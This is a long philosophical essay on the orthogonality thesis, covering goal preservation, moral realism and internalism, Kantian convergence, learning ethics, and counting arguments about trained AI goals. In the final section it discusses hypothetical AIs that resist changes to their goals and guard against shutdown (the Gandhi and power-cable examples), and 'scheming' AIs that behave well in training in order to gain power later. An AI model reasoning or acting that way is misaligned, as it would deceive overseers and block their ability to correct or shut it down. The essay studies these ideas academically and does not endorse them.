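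The third step extends the claim to superhuman AI. Suppose someone built an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a given action would lead to. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the Oracle about its options and choose the one that best achieved G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. So anyone who thinks a superintelligence could not have goal G must also think that nobody could build an Oracle. But every superintelligence needs to predict the results of its own actions, so a critic would have to explain why this ability could exist only in agents with certain goals. The argument assumes that the Oracle would answer honestly whatever the purpose of the question, which an Oracle with its own goals might not do.

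These arguments work best against what Armstrong calls convergence, the claim that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Armstrong acknowledges that the arguments are weaker against the more modest claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that he still spends the rest of his paper on convergence, a claim his opponents do not need. Armstrong also says he has not proved the thesis for agents that people could build. For those, he defends only the claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals very little.

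### Goals that protect themselves

Even if a machine starts out wanting paperclips, it might change its mind as it becomes more intelligent, especially if it can rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky's answer is a story about Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he expects that after taking it he would murder people, and he thinks now that this would be bad. The general argument is:

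1. An agent judges a change of goal by the goals it has at the time.
2. An agent that took on a different goal would usually do less for its present one.
3. So an agent that understands this will usually refuse to change.

A workshop planner whose utility function U counts paperclips would give a score of 0 to a plan that rewrites U to count splints, because it would then make no paperclips. It would give 15,000 to a plan that does the overhaul and then makes paperclips.

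The Gandhi argument helps the strong form by countering one reason for thinking that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not last, but it does not show that such an agent can exist. Geraschenko points out that an agent trying to preserve its preferences might find that this limits how powerful it can become.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can abandon its goal without being irrational. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have. Once Gandhi has swallowed the pill, he no longer has his old goal, so he is not failing to pursue any goal he has. Even if this is right about what rationality requires, it does not change what the workshop planner will do. Rewriting U is one of the planner's possible actions, and because it ranks actions by the total number of paperclips,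 it will rank that one near the bottom. The argument would matter more for an agent that ignored the long-term results of its actions.

Premise 2 has exceptions. Bostrom mentions an agent whose goal is to become motivated by compassion, and an agent that deletes part of its utility function because storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. Other people can also give an agent a reason to change its goals. Suppose a machine would gain 10,000 paperclips from Alice's help, and promises her a reward that would use up 2,000 of them. Once Alice has helped, giving her the reward would only reduce the number of paperclips, so the machine would not do it. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. But if the machine visibly rewrites its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, Alice helps, and the machine has a net gain of 8,000 paperclips.

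Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe many such cases, including threats and blackmail. They say that an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly see. They suggest that if many equally powerful machines competed fiercely, the survivors might all end up with nearly the same utility function. They conclude that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in some environments, such as one where the agent is by far the most powerful, but not in every environment. In all these cases the machine gives up some of its interest in paperclips to get more paperclips, not because it has realised that paperclips are worthless.

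### Whether the arguments also prove that 2 + 2 = 5

A critic may ask whether a brilliant mind that can want anything can also believe anything. An argument that such a mind can want anything proves too much if it would also prove that some brilliant minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital checks each argument for this flaw.

The argument from the size of the space of minds fails because it works equally well for any property a mind might have. Geraschenko compares it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers, even though mathematicians have proved that none does.

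Hume's argument is stronger when it says that preferences don't measure anything in the outside world, so a machine's preferences can vary without making its predictions worse. Beliefs about arithmetic are different. A machine that needs five bolts, takes two from each of two boxes and thinks it has five will fail whether it is making paperclips or splints. Wanting to make paperclips puts a machine at a disadvantage only in the sense that it won't make splints. It is not enough to say that a preference has causes inside the mind and that different causes would produce a different preference, because the same is true of beliefs about arithmetic.

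The Gandhi argument works less well for beliefs than for goals. Someone who thinks the sky is green would not want to become someone who thinks it is blue, because they would expect the new belief to be false. But they know that the sky might be blue and that looking up would settle the question, so they have a reason to look and change their mind. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to let an observation change its final goal, because it would not expect that to produce more paperclips. A planner can also be designed to take any objective as an input, but nobody has described an otherwise effective design that takes any answer to 2 + 2 as an input.

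The online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* objects that people often defend the thesis just by saying they can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. That would be poor evidence, since people can imagine many impossible things. But the workshop planner and AIXI are designs that anyone can examine, and examining them reveals no contradiction.

Geraschenko also worries that the argument from the size of the space of minds would imply that brilliant agents could have circular preferences, which defenders of the thesis say don't count as goals. If they exclude whatever turns out to be incompatible with intelligence, the thesis is true by definition and useless. If they exclude only what people already know to be incompatible, he thinks it is probably false, because researchers may discover more restrictions. Yudkowsky replied that the later arguments, such as the one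 about Gandhi, do not support circular preferences, and that nothing important depends on including them. He seems right about circular preferences, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions exclude them but allow a preference for paperclips. But his reply does not show that there are no further restrictions to discover.

### Whether every goal is equally easy to pursue well

In the same online discussion, some readers of the Arbital article put the probability that the thesis was true at 99%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2015) thought this far too confident. He was willing to suppose that an agent with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal. But real agents have limited resources, and an agent with one goal might use them less efficiently than an agent with another.

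Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think, say, 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and have about equally advanced technology. Christiano had a stricter standard in mind, under which the two agents' efficiency would converge as they became more advanced. Even if 50% efficiency were enough, he would only have called the thesis "very likely".

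He suggested several ways it could fail. Parts of a large agent might start working to spread themselves instead of serving the agent's goal, and preventing this might take constant effort. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence could spend less effort on prevention. Some useful algorithms might also be naturally suited to controlling the agent's own inputs, so redirecting them towards the outside world would always use up part of the agent's resources. If that part were a tenth, the agent would never get above 90% efficiency, however advanced it became.

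A third possibility is that an agent's goal has to influence its behaviour at many levels, so complex goals take more storage and communication than simple ones. An agent could store a complex goal indirectly, by wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope, but even the reference to the envelope might take more space than the simplest goals do.

These problems would probably affect human values more than paperclips, so Christiano considered most plausible failures of the thesis bad news, but he did not think small ones would be disastrous. In a rough model, two projects compete to take over the world, and luck typically doubles or halves a project's productivity. A project that is 5% less productive than its rival still has a 48% chance of winning.

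*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but describes another handicap it would face. As its understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep translating its old idea of a paperclip into new terms, while competitors with more flexible goals would not. This handicap, like Christiano's, is a conjecture, and nobody in the discussion measures it. Such handicaps would contradict the strong form, taken literally, but not the weak form. Their practical importance depends on their size. A handicap of 5% would hardly reassure anyone worried about a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but one of 99.9% probably would.

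### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Tarsney describes the orthogonality thesis as a premise in a common argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
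3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" in two ways. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

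Müller and Cannon also doubt that either meaning would work in both premises. A chess program has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it knows nothing beyond the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and think about things like its electricity supply. Humans can do this. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win so that they both enjoy the game. If a machine can step outside the game to think about electricity, Müller and Cannon see no reason it could not also consider whether winning is worthwhile.

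Müller and Cannon give the example of "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who accept the risk argument expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They apparently don't expect it to conclude that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

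Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since humans can, though he leaves open how often it would. He also agrees that it would act on any goal it adopted. But he thinks it would rarely adopt a new goal because, like Gandhi, it would judge the new goal by its current one.

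A paperclip maximiser might still change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser agrees to care about preserving ecosystems instead, the more powerful AI will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser would accept, because that leads to more paperclips.

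Häggström says of the supposedly impossible thoughts that considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any claim that humans can. It could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, for example, but the more intelligent it was, the less likely it would be to believe it. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, AlphaGo+++ would be correct to deny that killing everyone has negative utility, as long as doing so did not reduce its number of wins.

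That reply doesn't cover a machine that learns what people mean by such words and agrees that, in their sense, killing everyone would be terrible. Dung has a better answer for this case. A superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what it morally ought to do, and could write excellent papers on ethics, without wanting to act on its conclusions. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and moral reasoning is an ability, so even if "general intelligence" includes moral reasoning, a generally intelligent machine could still want only paperclips.

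The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people reflect on their goals and change them. They suggest that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal. But that person would also want food, rest and company, and could judge the counting by how it affected those. Müller and Cannon say that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another, but an agent with only one final goal has nothing to weigh it against. Häggström adds that people are flexible partly because they do not clearly know what they want. The human example is therefore a reason to expect changes of mind from agents with many goals or vague ones, and an AI system could turn out to be such an agent, but it is much weaker evidence about a paperclip maximiser, which has one clear goal.

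There could also be moral truths that motivate any mind that understands them, whatever it wanted before. If so, a very intelligent agent could not go on wanting only paperclips. Häggström doubts that such truths exist, but he concedes that his reply is somewhat circular because it assumes a superintelligence can have a stable goal like making paperclips.

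## Whether knowing what is right would change an agent's goals

Häggström has a name for the possibility that moral truths would change the goals of any sufficiently intelligent agent: the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires several disputed claims to be true at once. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them, a view called moral realism.
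2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent will learn these truths.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths will act on them.
4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström examined moral realism and three other challenges to Bostrom's account of AI goals and found them far from conclusive.

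Premise 3 is a stronger claim than motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists reject even the weaker claim, since they think a person can judge that an act is right and have no wish to do it.

Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards externalism. The share who hold both realism and internalism could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 27%. But Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which makes sense because realists think of moral truths as facts, and people can know most facts without caring about them. The true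 share is therefore probably below 27%.

### Whether a superintelligence would know what is right

A superintelligence would be better than people at finding most things out, but moral truths could be an exception. A machine that was wrong about the strength of steel would discover its mistake when a bridge it designed fell down, but a false belief about whether it ought to keep promises may never lead it to make a wrong prediction. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's views, points out that he only needs to claim that high intelligence may not bring true beliefs in the areas people would like. This is harder to refute than the claim that a superintelligence would never acquire true beliefs.

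*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a 2023 online essay, compares moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge. It argues that a machine that could take over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there are no married bachelors, though it can't observe either fact directly. If it can work out such facts, the essay argues, it can work out moral facts too. The essay also points to humans, whom evolution shaped to have children but who became able to reason about ethics.

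One weakness of the comparison is that a false moral view need not make a machine build bad machinery, as an error in calculus would, or contradict itself, as a belief in married bachelors would. One commenter on the essay compares the space of beliefs to a spider's web with many clusters of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning takes a thinker towards a nearby cluster, but nothing marks out the true one, so a thinker who starts in the wrong place may never find it. The essay's author replied that reasoning can also reveal deep truths that a thinker did not start with, but neither of them has a way to test this.

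Human moral knowledge is open to doubt for a related reason. Evolution presumably favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that such doubts complicate both stating and solving the problem of AI alignment. A machine might inherit people's mistakes if it learned ethics from them, but it would need some other starting point if it ignored them.

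So premise 2 is uncertain. But a machine could at least learn everything people have written about ethics and reason about it better than they can. Suppose it reaches the correct conclusions.

### The amoralist

Philosophers would call a professor of ethics an amoralist if they gave excellent moral advice and wrote careful papers on why cruelty is wrong, but had no desire to avoid being cruel. Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real examples.

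Externalists can say that the professor knows cruelty is wrong and doesn't care. Strong internalists can't say this, because they think a sincere moral judgement always comes with some motivation. But as Dung points out, they don't usually deny that such professors could exist. Instead, they say that the professor isn't really judging that cruelty is wrong. Some think the professor uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. Others think the professor lacks full competence with the word.

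Dung applies the same reasoning to machines. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the statement did not express a sincere moral judgement, but it does not rule out either the statement or the killing. On this reading, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Similarly, no bachelor is married, by definition, but that does not prevent a bachelor from marrying.

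The argument needs premises 2 and 3 to be true under the same meaning of "knowing what is right", and the reply casts doubt on whether they are. If the phrase means being able to tell right acts from wrong ones and explain the difference, a superintelligence could probably do it, but strong internalism doesn't imply that it would care. If knowing what is right also requires being motivated to do it, then whoever knows it does care, at least somewhat, but intelligence may not be enough for that kind of knowledge.

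A defender could say that a machine without the second kind of knowledge would not be fully intelligent. But it is hard to say what the machine would be unable to do, since it could predict the verdicts of the wisest human judge and find the mistakes in anyone's moral arguments. Whether its moral concepts would still match ours is a separate question.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, conditional internalism, on which moral judgements motivate people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal. On this view, a severely depressed person could see that they ought to visit a sick friend and feel no urge to go. A machine could easily fail to be psychologically normal in any human sense. Other versions require the agent to be practically rational, which would help the argument only if every sufficiently intelligent agent had to be rational in that way.

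Internalism also leaves open how strong the motivation is. Earlier, the paperclip maximiser chose between ten billion paperclips with the cities left standing and eleven billion with the cities' steel. Suppose it now judges that destroying the cities is wrong, and gives this judgement as much weight as the loss of 100 million paperclips. Destroying the cities is then worth 10.9 billion paperclips to it, which is still more than ten billion. The machine no longer wants only paperclips, but it still destroys the cities. Häggström's version of the argument avoids this problem by requiring that moral knowledge compel action, which makes it much harder to defend.

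### Pain on future Tuesdays

The 2023 essay argues that a very intelligent agent would have to be rational in a way that affects what it wants. It uses Parfit's example of a man who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. According to the essay, if he were fully rational, he would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. The essay claims that a machine millions of times more intelligent than von Neumann would similarly realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

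The example is good because nearly everyone feels that something is wrong with this man. But Parfit was careful to give him no relevant false beliefs. The man knows that the operation on Tuesday will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is just a name on a calendar, so a more intelligent version of him would have no mistake to correct.

In Parfit's story, the man ignores pain on future Tuesdays, but when Tuesday arrives he cares about his pain in the normal way. This gives him one problem as a planner. Suppose he is due to have a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay $10 to have a much more painful operation on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday morning he would pay another $10 to go back to the original plan, leaving him with the operation he started with and $20 less.

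A better planner would want to avoid this. He could do so by caring about pain on every day of the week, or by consistently ignoring pain on Tuesdays, even when it is Tuesday. The second solution works equally well for planning, since it amounts to having a utility function that subtracts the pain felt on every day except Tuesday. Like any utility function, it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Better planning can therefore remove the inconsistency without making the man care about pain on Tuesdays.

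The philosopher Sharon Street has defended this consistent version. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her imagined character, Indy, whose psychology changes every Tuesday, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. On that day he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Because he stays calm and doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, his indifference to the pain seems less crazy.

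*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy's preference differs from the one Parfit described. If Indy were locked in a dungeon and lost track of time, he could notice that he no longer minded pain and conclude that it must be Tuesday. He is indifferent to pain that doesn't bother him, which happens to come on Tuesdays. To separate the two preferences, the paper has him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would inflict either one, but on Tuesday it would also make him believe that it was Wednesday, so his usual detachment wouldn't help. If he picks Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, his preference seems as irrational as ever.

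This is a convincing objection to Street's way of making the preference look reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone with the preference must be stupid. Someone could choose the intense suffering while understanding exactly what the machine would do and how it would feel. If Parfit is right that this choice is irrational, a preference can be irrational without any failure of prediction or planning. That supports the orthogonality thesis, at least as Bostrom defines intelligence. The essay would need to show that an agent with enough of Bostrom's kind of intelligence must also become rational in Parfit's sense, and Parfit's example does not show this.

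Judging which preferences are irrational is also hard in more ordinary cases. Most people would rather have a painful experience behind them than ahead of them, and many think this is sensible. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that it is surprisingly hard to explain why some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not.

Another argument in the essay relies less on the word "rational". If a machine driven to make paperclips ever felt pleasure, it might discover that pleasure was better. This is one of the more plausible ways learning something could change a goal, since pleasure does seem to attract whoever feels it. But the machine might not be able to feel anything, and if it could, it might pursue only its own pleasure. To get from there to concern for other people, the essay relies on Parfit's argument that the distinction between oneself and others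 is arbitrary, which it describes as controversial.

The essay doesn't claim to have shown that a superintelligence must be moral. Its author gives moral realism a probability of about 85% and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. The essay then raises the figure for realism to 92.5% with a wager. If realism is false, nothing matters, so people lose nothing by assuming it is true. That might be a reason to act as if realism were true, but it doesn't make realism more probable, and it has no bearing on how a machine would behave if there were no moral truths.

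### Whether rational agents' values converge

Followers of Immanuel Kant have tried to derive morality from reasoning itself. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden, 2018) describes a dispute between Street and the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Both are constructivists, who hold that things are valuable because of what follows from the point of view of someone who already values things. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, which in one version requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Street thinks that an agent's reasons depend on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". On her view, someone who can remain indifferent to other people's suffering without contradiction has no reason to relieve it.

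Korsgaard's view would give every rational agent some of the same commitments. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, mention a similar idea from Alan Gewirth, which at least one writer has used to predict that AI systems would converge on certain moral systems. Gewirth's argument, in outline, is:

1. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any of my goals.
2. So I have to claim a right to them.
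3. My only basis for this claim is that I am an agent with goals.
4. Other agents have the same basis for the same claim, so I have to accept that they have the same right.

A paperclip maximiser could avoid the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. It needs electricity and can predict that it will make fewer paperclips if someone cuts the power cable, so it has good reason to guard the cable. But it doesn't have to think that cutting the cable would violate its rights, so it doesn't contradict itself by ignoring the rights of others.

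Even an agent that did claim rights for itself might not respect the rights of others. If Gewirth is correct, this agent would contradict itself by denying other agents' rights. But people often hold contradictory views about their rights and still run successful businesses. To show that a superintelligence must be moral, a Kantian would also have to show that it could neither leave such a contradiction unresolved nor resolve it by giving up the claim to its own rights.

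Walden suggests that social norms lie between Korsgaard's universal principles and Street's individual starting points. For example, a man called Igor arrives at a museum and joins the queue. He doesn't weigh up the benefits of queuing, and it never occurs to him to walk past everyone, because he has absorbed a norm that shapes which options he considers. Walden compares such norms to English grammar, which language doesn't require but which an individual speaker can't simply decide to change. If these norms help to determine what people have reason to do, people who grew up in the same society could agree about a great deal that a machine with a different history would have no reason to accept.

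*What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, describes another way values might converge. More knowledge makes nearly every goal easier to achieve, so all rational agents would try to understand the universe. In doing so, they might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, which might change what they want. None of this is known to be false, but the essay presents it only as a possibility. It also acknowledges that a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wants without being a rational agent in the relevant sense, and that its values might then never converge with anyone's.

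The essay warns that convergence could be bad for humans. It argues that machines will look after us reliably only if they understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and relationships, which requires them to be rational agents. If Kant was right, the values of such machines would converge, and they might converge on a purpose to which humans are irrelevant. Trying to make machines friendly could then leave us worse off.

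A reader objected that Kantians regard the categorical imperative as a formal principle, which does not direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, a machine that accepted it might keep its final goal of making paperclips and look for permissible ways to pursue it. That would be much better than destroying the cities, but agents could then agree about morality and still want very different things.

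### Learning morality along with everything else

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a more down-to-earth reason to expect intelligent machines to be moral, based on how children learn. A baby depends on other people to meet its needs, so it has to learn to predict what they will do. To do this well, it has to represent what they want and believe, even when this differs from what it wants and believes itself. Moral judgement requires the same ability. Children who understand other minds better tend to have better relationships with their peers. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures will also resist an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or does too much harm.

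Babies also have to trust people before they have evidence that it is safe, because they can only get that evidence by trusting. Toddlers will help a stranger who is struggling with a task without being promised a reward. Railton thinks this tendency to trust and cooperate is as important to human learning as memory and perception, and helps explain why humans have achieved so much more than chimpanzees.

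He suggests that there may be a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to moral considerations. If so, it would be hard to remove a machine's morality without damaging its intelligence. Psychopaths provide some evidence for this connection, because they tend to have serious problems with attention, self-control and predicting bad outcomes, including for themselves.

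Railton's surveys of his own students also suggest that moral judgement draws on general knowledge of people. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a man, who will step onto the track and die. Between 60% and 70% of students said you should not beckon. In another case, you can wave the five workers off the track, but another man will see you and step onto it. Between 70% and 90% said you should wave. The students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but most said waving would make no difference. Railton suspects they were partly asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing. He acknowledges that these were informal polls in lectures, so the results are only suggestive.

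All of this makes it plausible that a machine with a good general understanding of people would also be good at moral judgement, but it is less clear that the machine would care about them. A con artist knows what victims want and fear, and uses this knowledge against them. Railton himself says that an artificial system could do without human feelings if it modelled other people's inner states well and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. A machine could model people perfectly without giving their goals that weight.

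Railton has a partial answer. He admits that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but says that they take advantage of communities that others have built. Building a community that is good at gaining knowledge requires cooperation. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept its data to gain an advantage. This is a good reason for a machine to cooperate while it has something to learn from others. A machine that could make thousands of copies of itself might need to cooperate only with those copies, and would then have less reason to cooperate with us.

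Railton expects superintelligent machines to see that humans are more valuable as partners than as servants, "especially if we've had the sense to enable them to grow up socially". Dung notes that Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. If Railton's hypothesis is right, we have reason to expect morality from machines that learn as children do, but much less reason to expect it from machines trained in other ways.

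*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online post, makes a more general argument that superintelligent agents will probably be moral if there are moral truths. The argument is that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs tend to influence final goals. The post accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might exist among all possible designs, and that a strong form of externalism would block the argument.

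Even if intelligent agents tend to have true moral beliefs, and agents with true moral beliefs tend to have good goals, intelligent agents may not tend to have good goals. Suppose that, across many agents, intelligence had a correlation of 0.6 with true moral beliefs, and true moral beliefs had a correlation of 0.6 with good goals. Although both correlations are fairly strong, the correlation between intelligence and good goals could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It could be negative if, for example, intelligent agents were also much better at finding excuses. Finding out whether more intelligent machines have better goals therefore requires studying machines directly.

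The evidence from existing systems is hard to interpret. According to Myers and Everett, more capable AI systems tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but largely because developers put a lot of work into training them to. Capable models without this training do not show the same agreement.

Myers and Everett also give a reason to be wary of our intuitions about the question. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In two of them, participants rated an AI comparable to current systems, then read that a breakthrough had greatly increased its intelligence, and rated it again. Participants rated it as more moral the second time, although nothing they had read was about its morality.

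### Realism and orthogonality together

Most combinations of positions on moral realism and the orthogonality thesis are consistent, although people sometimes write as if the two were opposites. The table shows what several views imply about a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

| View | Could this superintelligence exist? |
|---|---|
| There are no objective moral truths, and an agent's reasons depend on what it already values | Yes |
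| There are objective moral truths, but intelligence isn't enough to discover them | Yes |
| Every superintelligence would know the moral truths, but could be indifferent to them | Yes |
| Every superintelligence would know the moral truths and care about them at least slightly | No, but one that cared far more about paperclips could |
| Every superintelligence would know the moral truths and always act on them | No |
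| There are no moral truths independent of what agents value, but reasoning leads every agent to the same moral values and makes it act on them | No |

Someone can reject both moral realism and the orthogonality thesis by holding the strong Kantian view in the last row. A realist can accept the thesis by being an externalist or by doubting that intelligence is enough to discover moral truths.

Some forms of realism would make convergence even less likely. Street has imagined communities whose words for "good" pick out different properties, with no independent standard for whose use is right. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) reports a reply by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who asks why both communities could not be stating mind-independent truths. If he is right, two communities could act very differently without disagreeing about anything. For example, a machine might have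 a word for whatever increases the number of paperclips, and everything it said with that word could be objectively true.

Häggström considers a superintelligence that might revise its final goal many times before settling on one. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could settle on almost any goal, and the Tall Order suggests that it could settle only on the goal that morality prescribes. He also describes possibilities between these extremes. For example, there might be a few dozen goals on which it could settle. Its designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they could still try to start it near one of the better goals.

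Even if the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence might not be good for us. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality requires agents to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are a very inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we would keep the Milky Way and let the machine convert everything else it could reach. But people could insist on this only if they could choose the machine's values. If every superintelligence does what morality requires, they can't make that choice, and the machine will leave us the Milky Way only if morality allows it.

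## Which values trained systems are likely to have

The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have, and leaves open which goals AIs are likely to have. It is consistent with every AI that companies ever build wanting roughly what its developers intended, and also with none of them doing so. Estimating how likely these outcomes are requires evidence about how developers build and train AIs.

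Critics of the orthogonality thesis complain that people move from the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good values, to the claim that an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its values, to the belief that a superintelligence will almost certainly have terrible ones. The name may be partly responsible, since statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. But intelligence and goals could be closely correlated even if every combination is possible, just as few jockeys are very tall even though a very tall person can become one.

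Several things could produce a correlation like this in AI. Nearly all developers want systems that people can live with, and they might succeed in building them. It might also be hard for a system to learn to understand social life without picking up some of the motives that go with that understanding in humans. But if Bostrom is right that a machine for calculating digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human-like values, the correlation could be an unwelcome one, in which very capable systems tend to have very simple goals.

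### From counting goals to predicting them

A common argument tries to get from the number of possible goals to a prediction. An online post called *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a version that goes roughly like this:

1. The goals of a superintelligent AI will lie somewhere in a vast space of possible goals.
2. The goals compatible with human survival take up only a tiny corner of that space.
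3. We have no good reason to believe that training selects strongly for that corner.
4. So a superintelligent AI probably won't have goals compatible with human survival.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but counting goals doesn't give a probability without an assumption about how the goals get chosen. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute a narrower argument of the same kind. It comes from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. According to the argument, an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning the reward helps it pursue that goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers,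 so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful, because they would do well on their training examples but fail on new ones. In one study, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁹⁶⁵⁶¹ different functions give the right answer to all 992 examples. A function picked at random from these would get about one new sum in 20,000 right. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail at new sums, but it can do them.

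Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such networks by rewarding failure on a separate set of examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than guessing on new ones. Ordinary training passes close to many networks like these, yet in the team's experiment it ended at one that got 98.5% of new examples right.

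Belrose and Pope argue that both arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The principle works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect dice to often balance on a corner.

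One reader replied that overfitting looks harmless now only because researchers worked hard to find methods that avoid it. Before they succeeded, it was sensible to expect the problem, and nobody has yet solved the corresponding problem for goals. This is a fair point about how worried to be, but the reader also concedes that the outcome depends on the training method, which a count of possible goals leaves out.

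A more serious problem with the comparison is that the new sums were much like the old ones. Two goals can produce the same behaviour in every training situation and different behaviour later. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the edge. Going right was one of a few simple aims that fitted its training, so its behaviour was nothing like what we would expect from a goal drawn at random from all possible ones. Training had narrowed the range of goals enormously, but not to the one the researchers intended.

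Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained AI has an inner goal that explains everything else it does. They think talk of goals just summarises patterns of behaviour, and they illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies. In a pond, small black dots are nearly always flies, so natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think there is no further fact about what the frog is really aiming at, and that it is enough for the frog to behave the right way wherever it is likely to live.

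That may be enough for a frog that stays in its pond. But people will use AI systems in situations that the developers never tried, where the equivalent of a dot may not be the equivalent of a fly. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Calling the patterns habits instead of goals doesn't answer that question.

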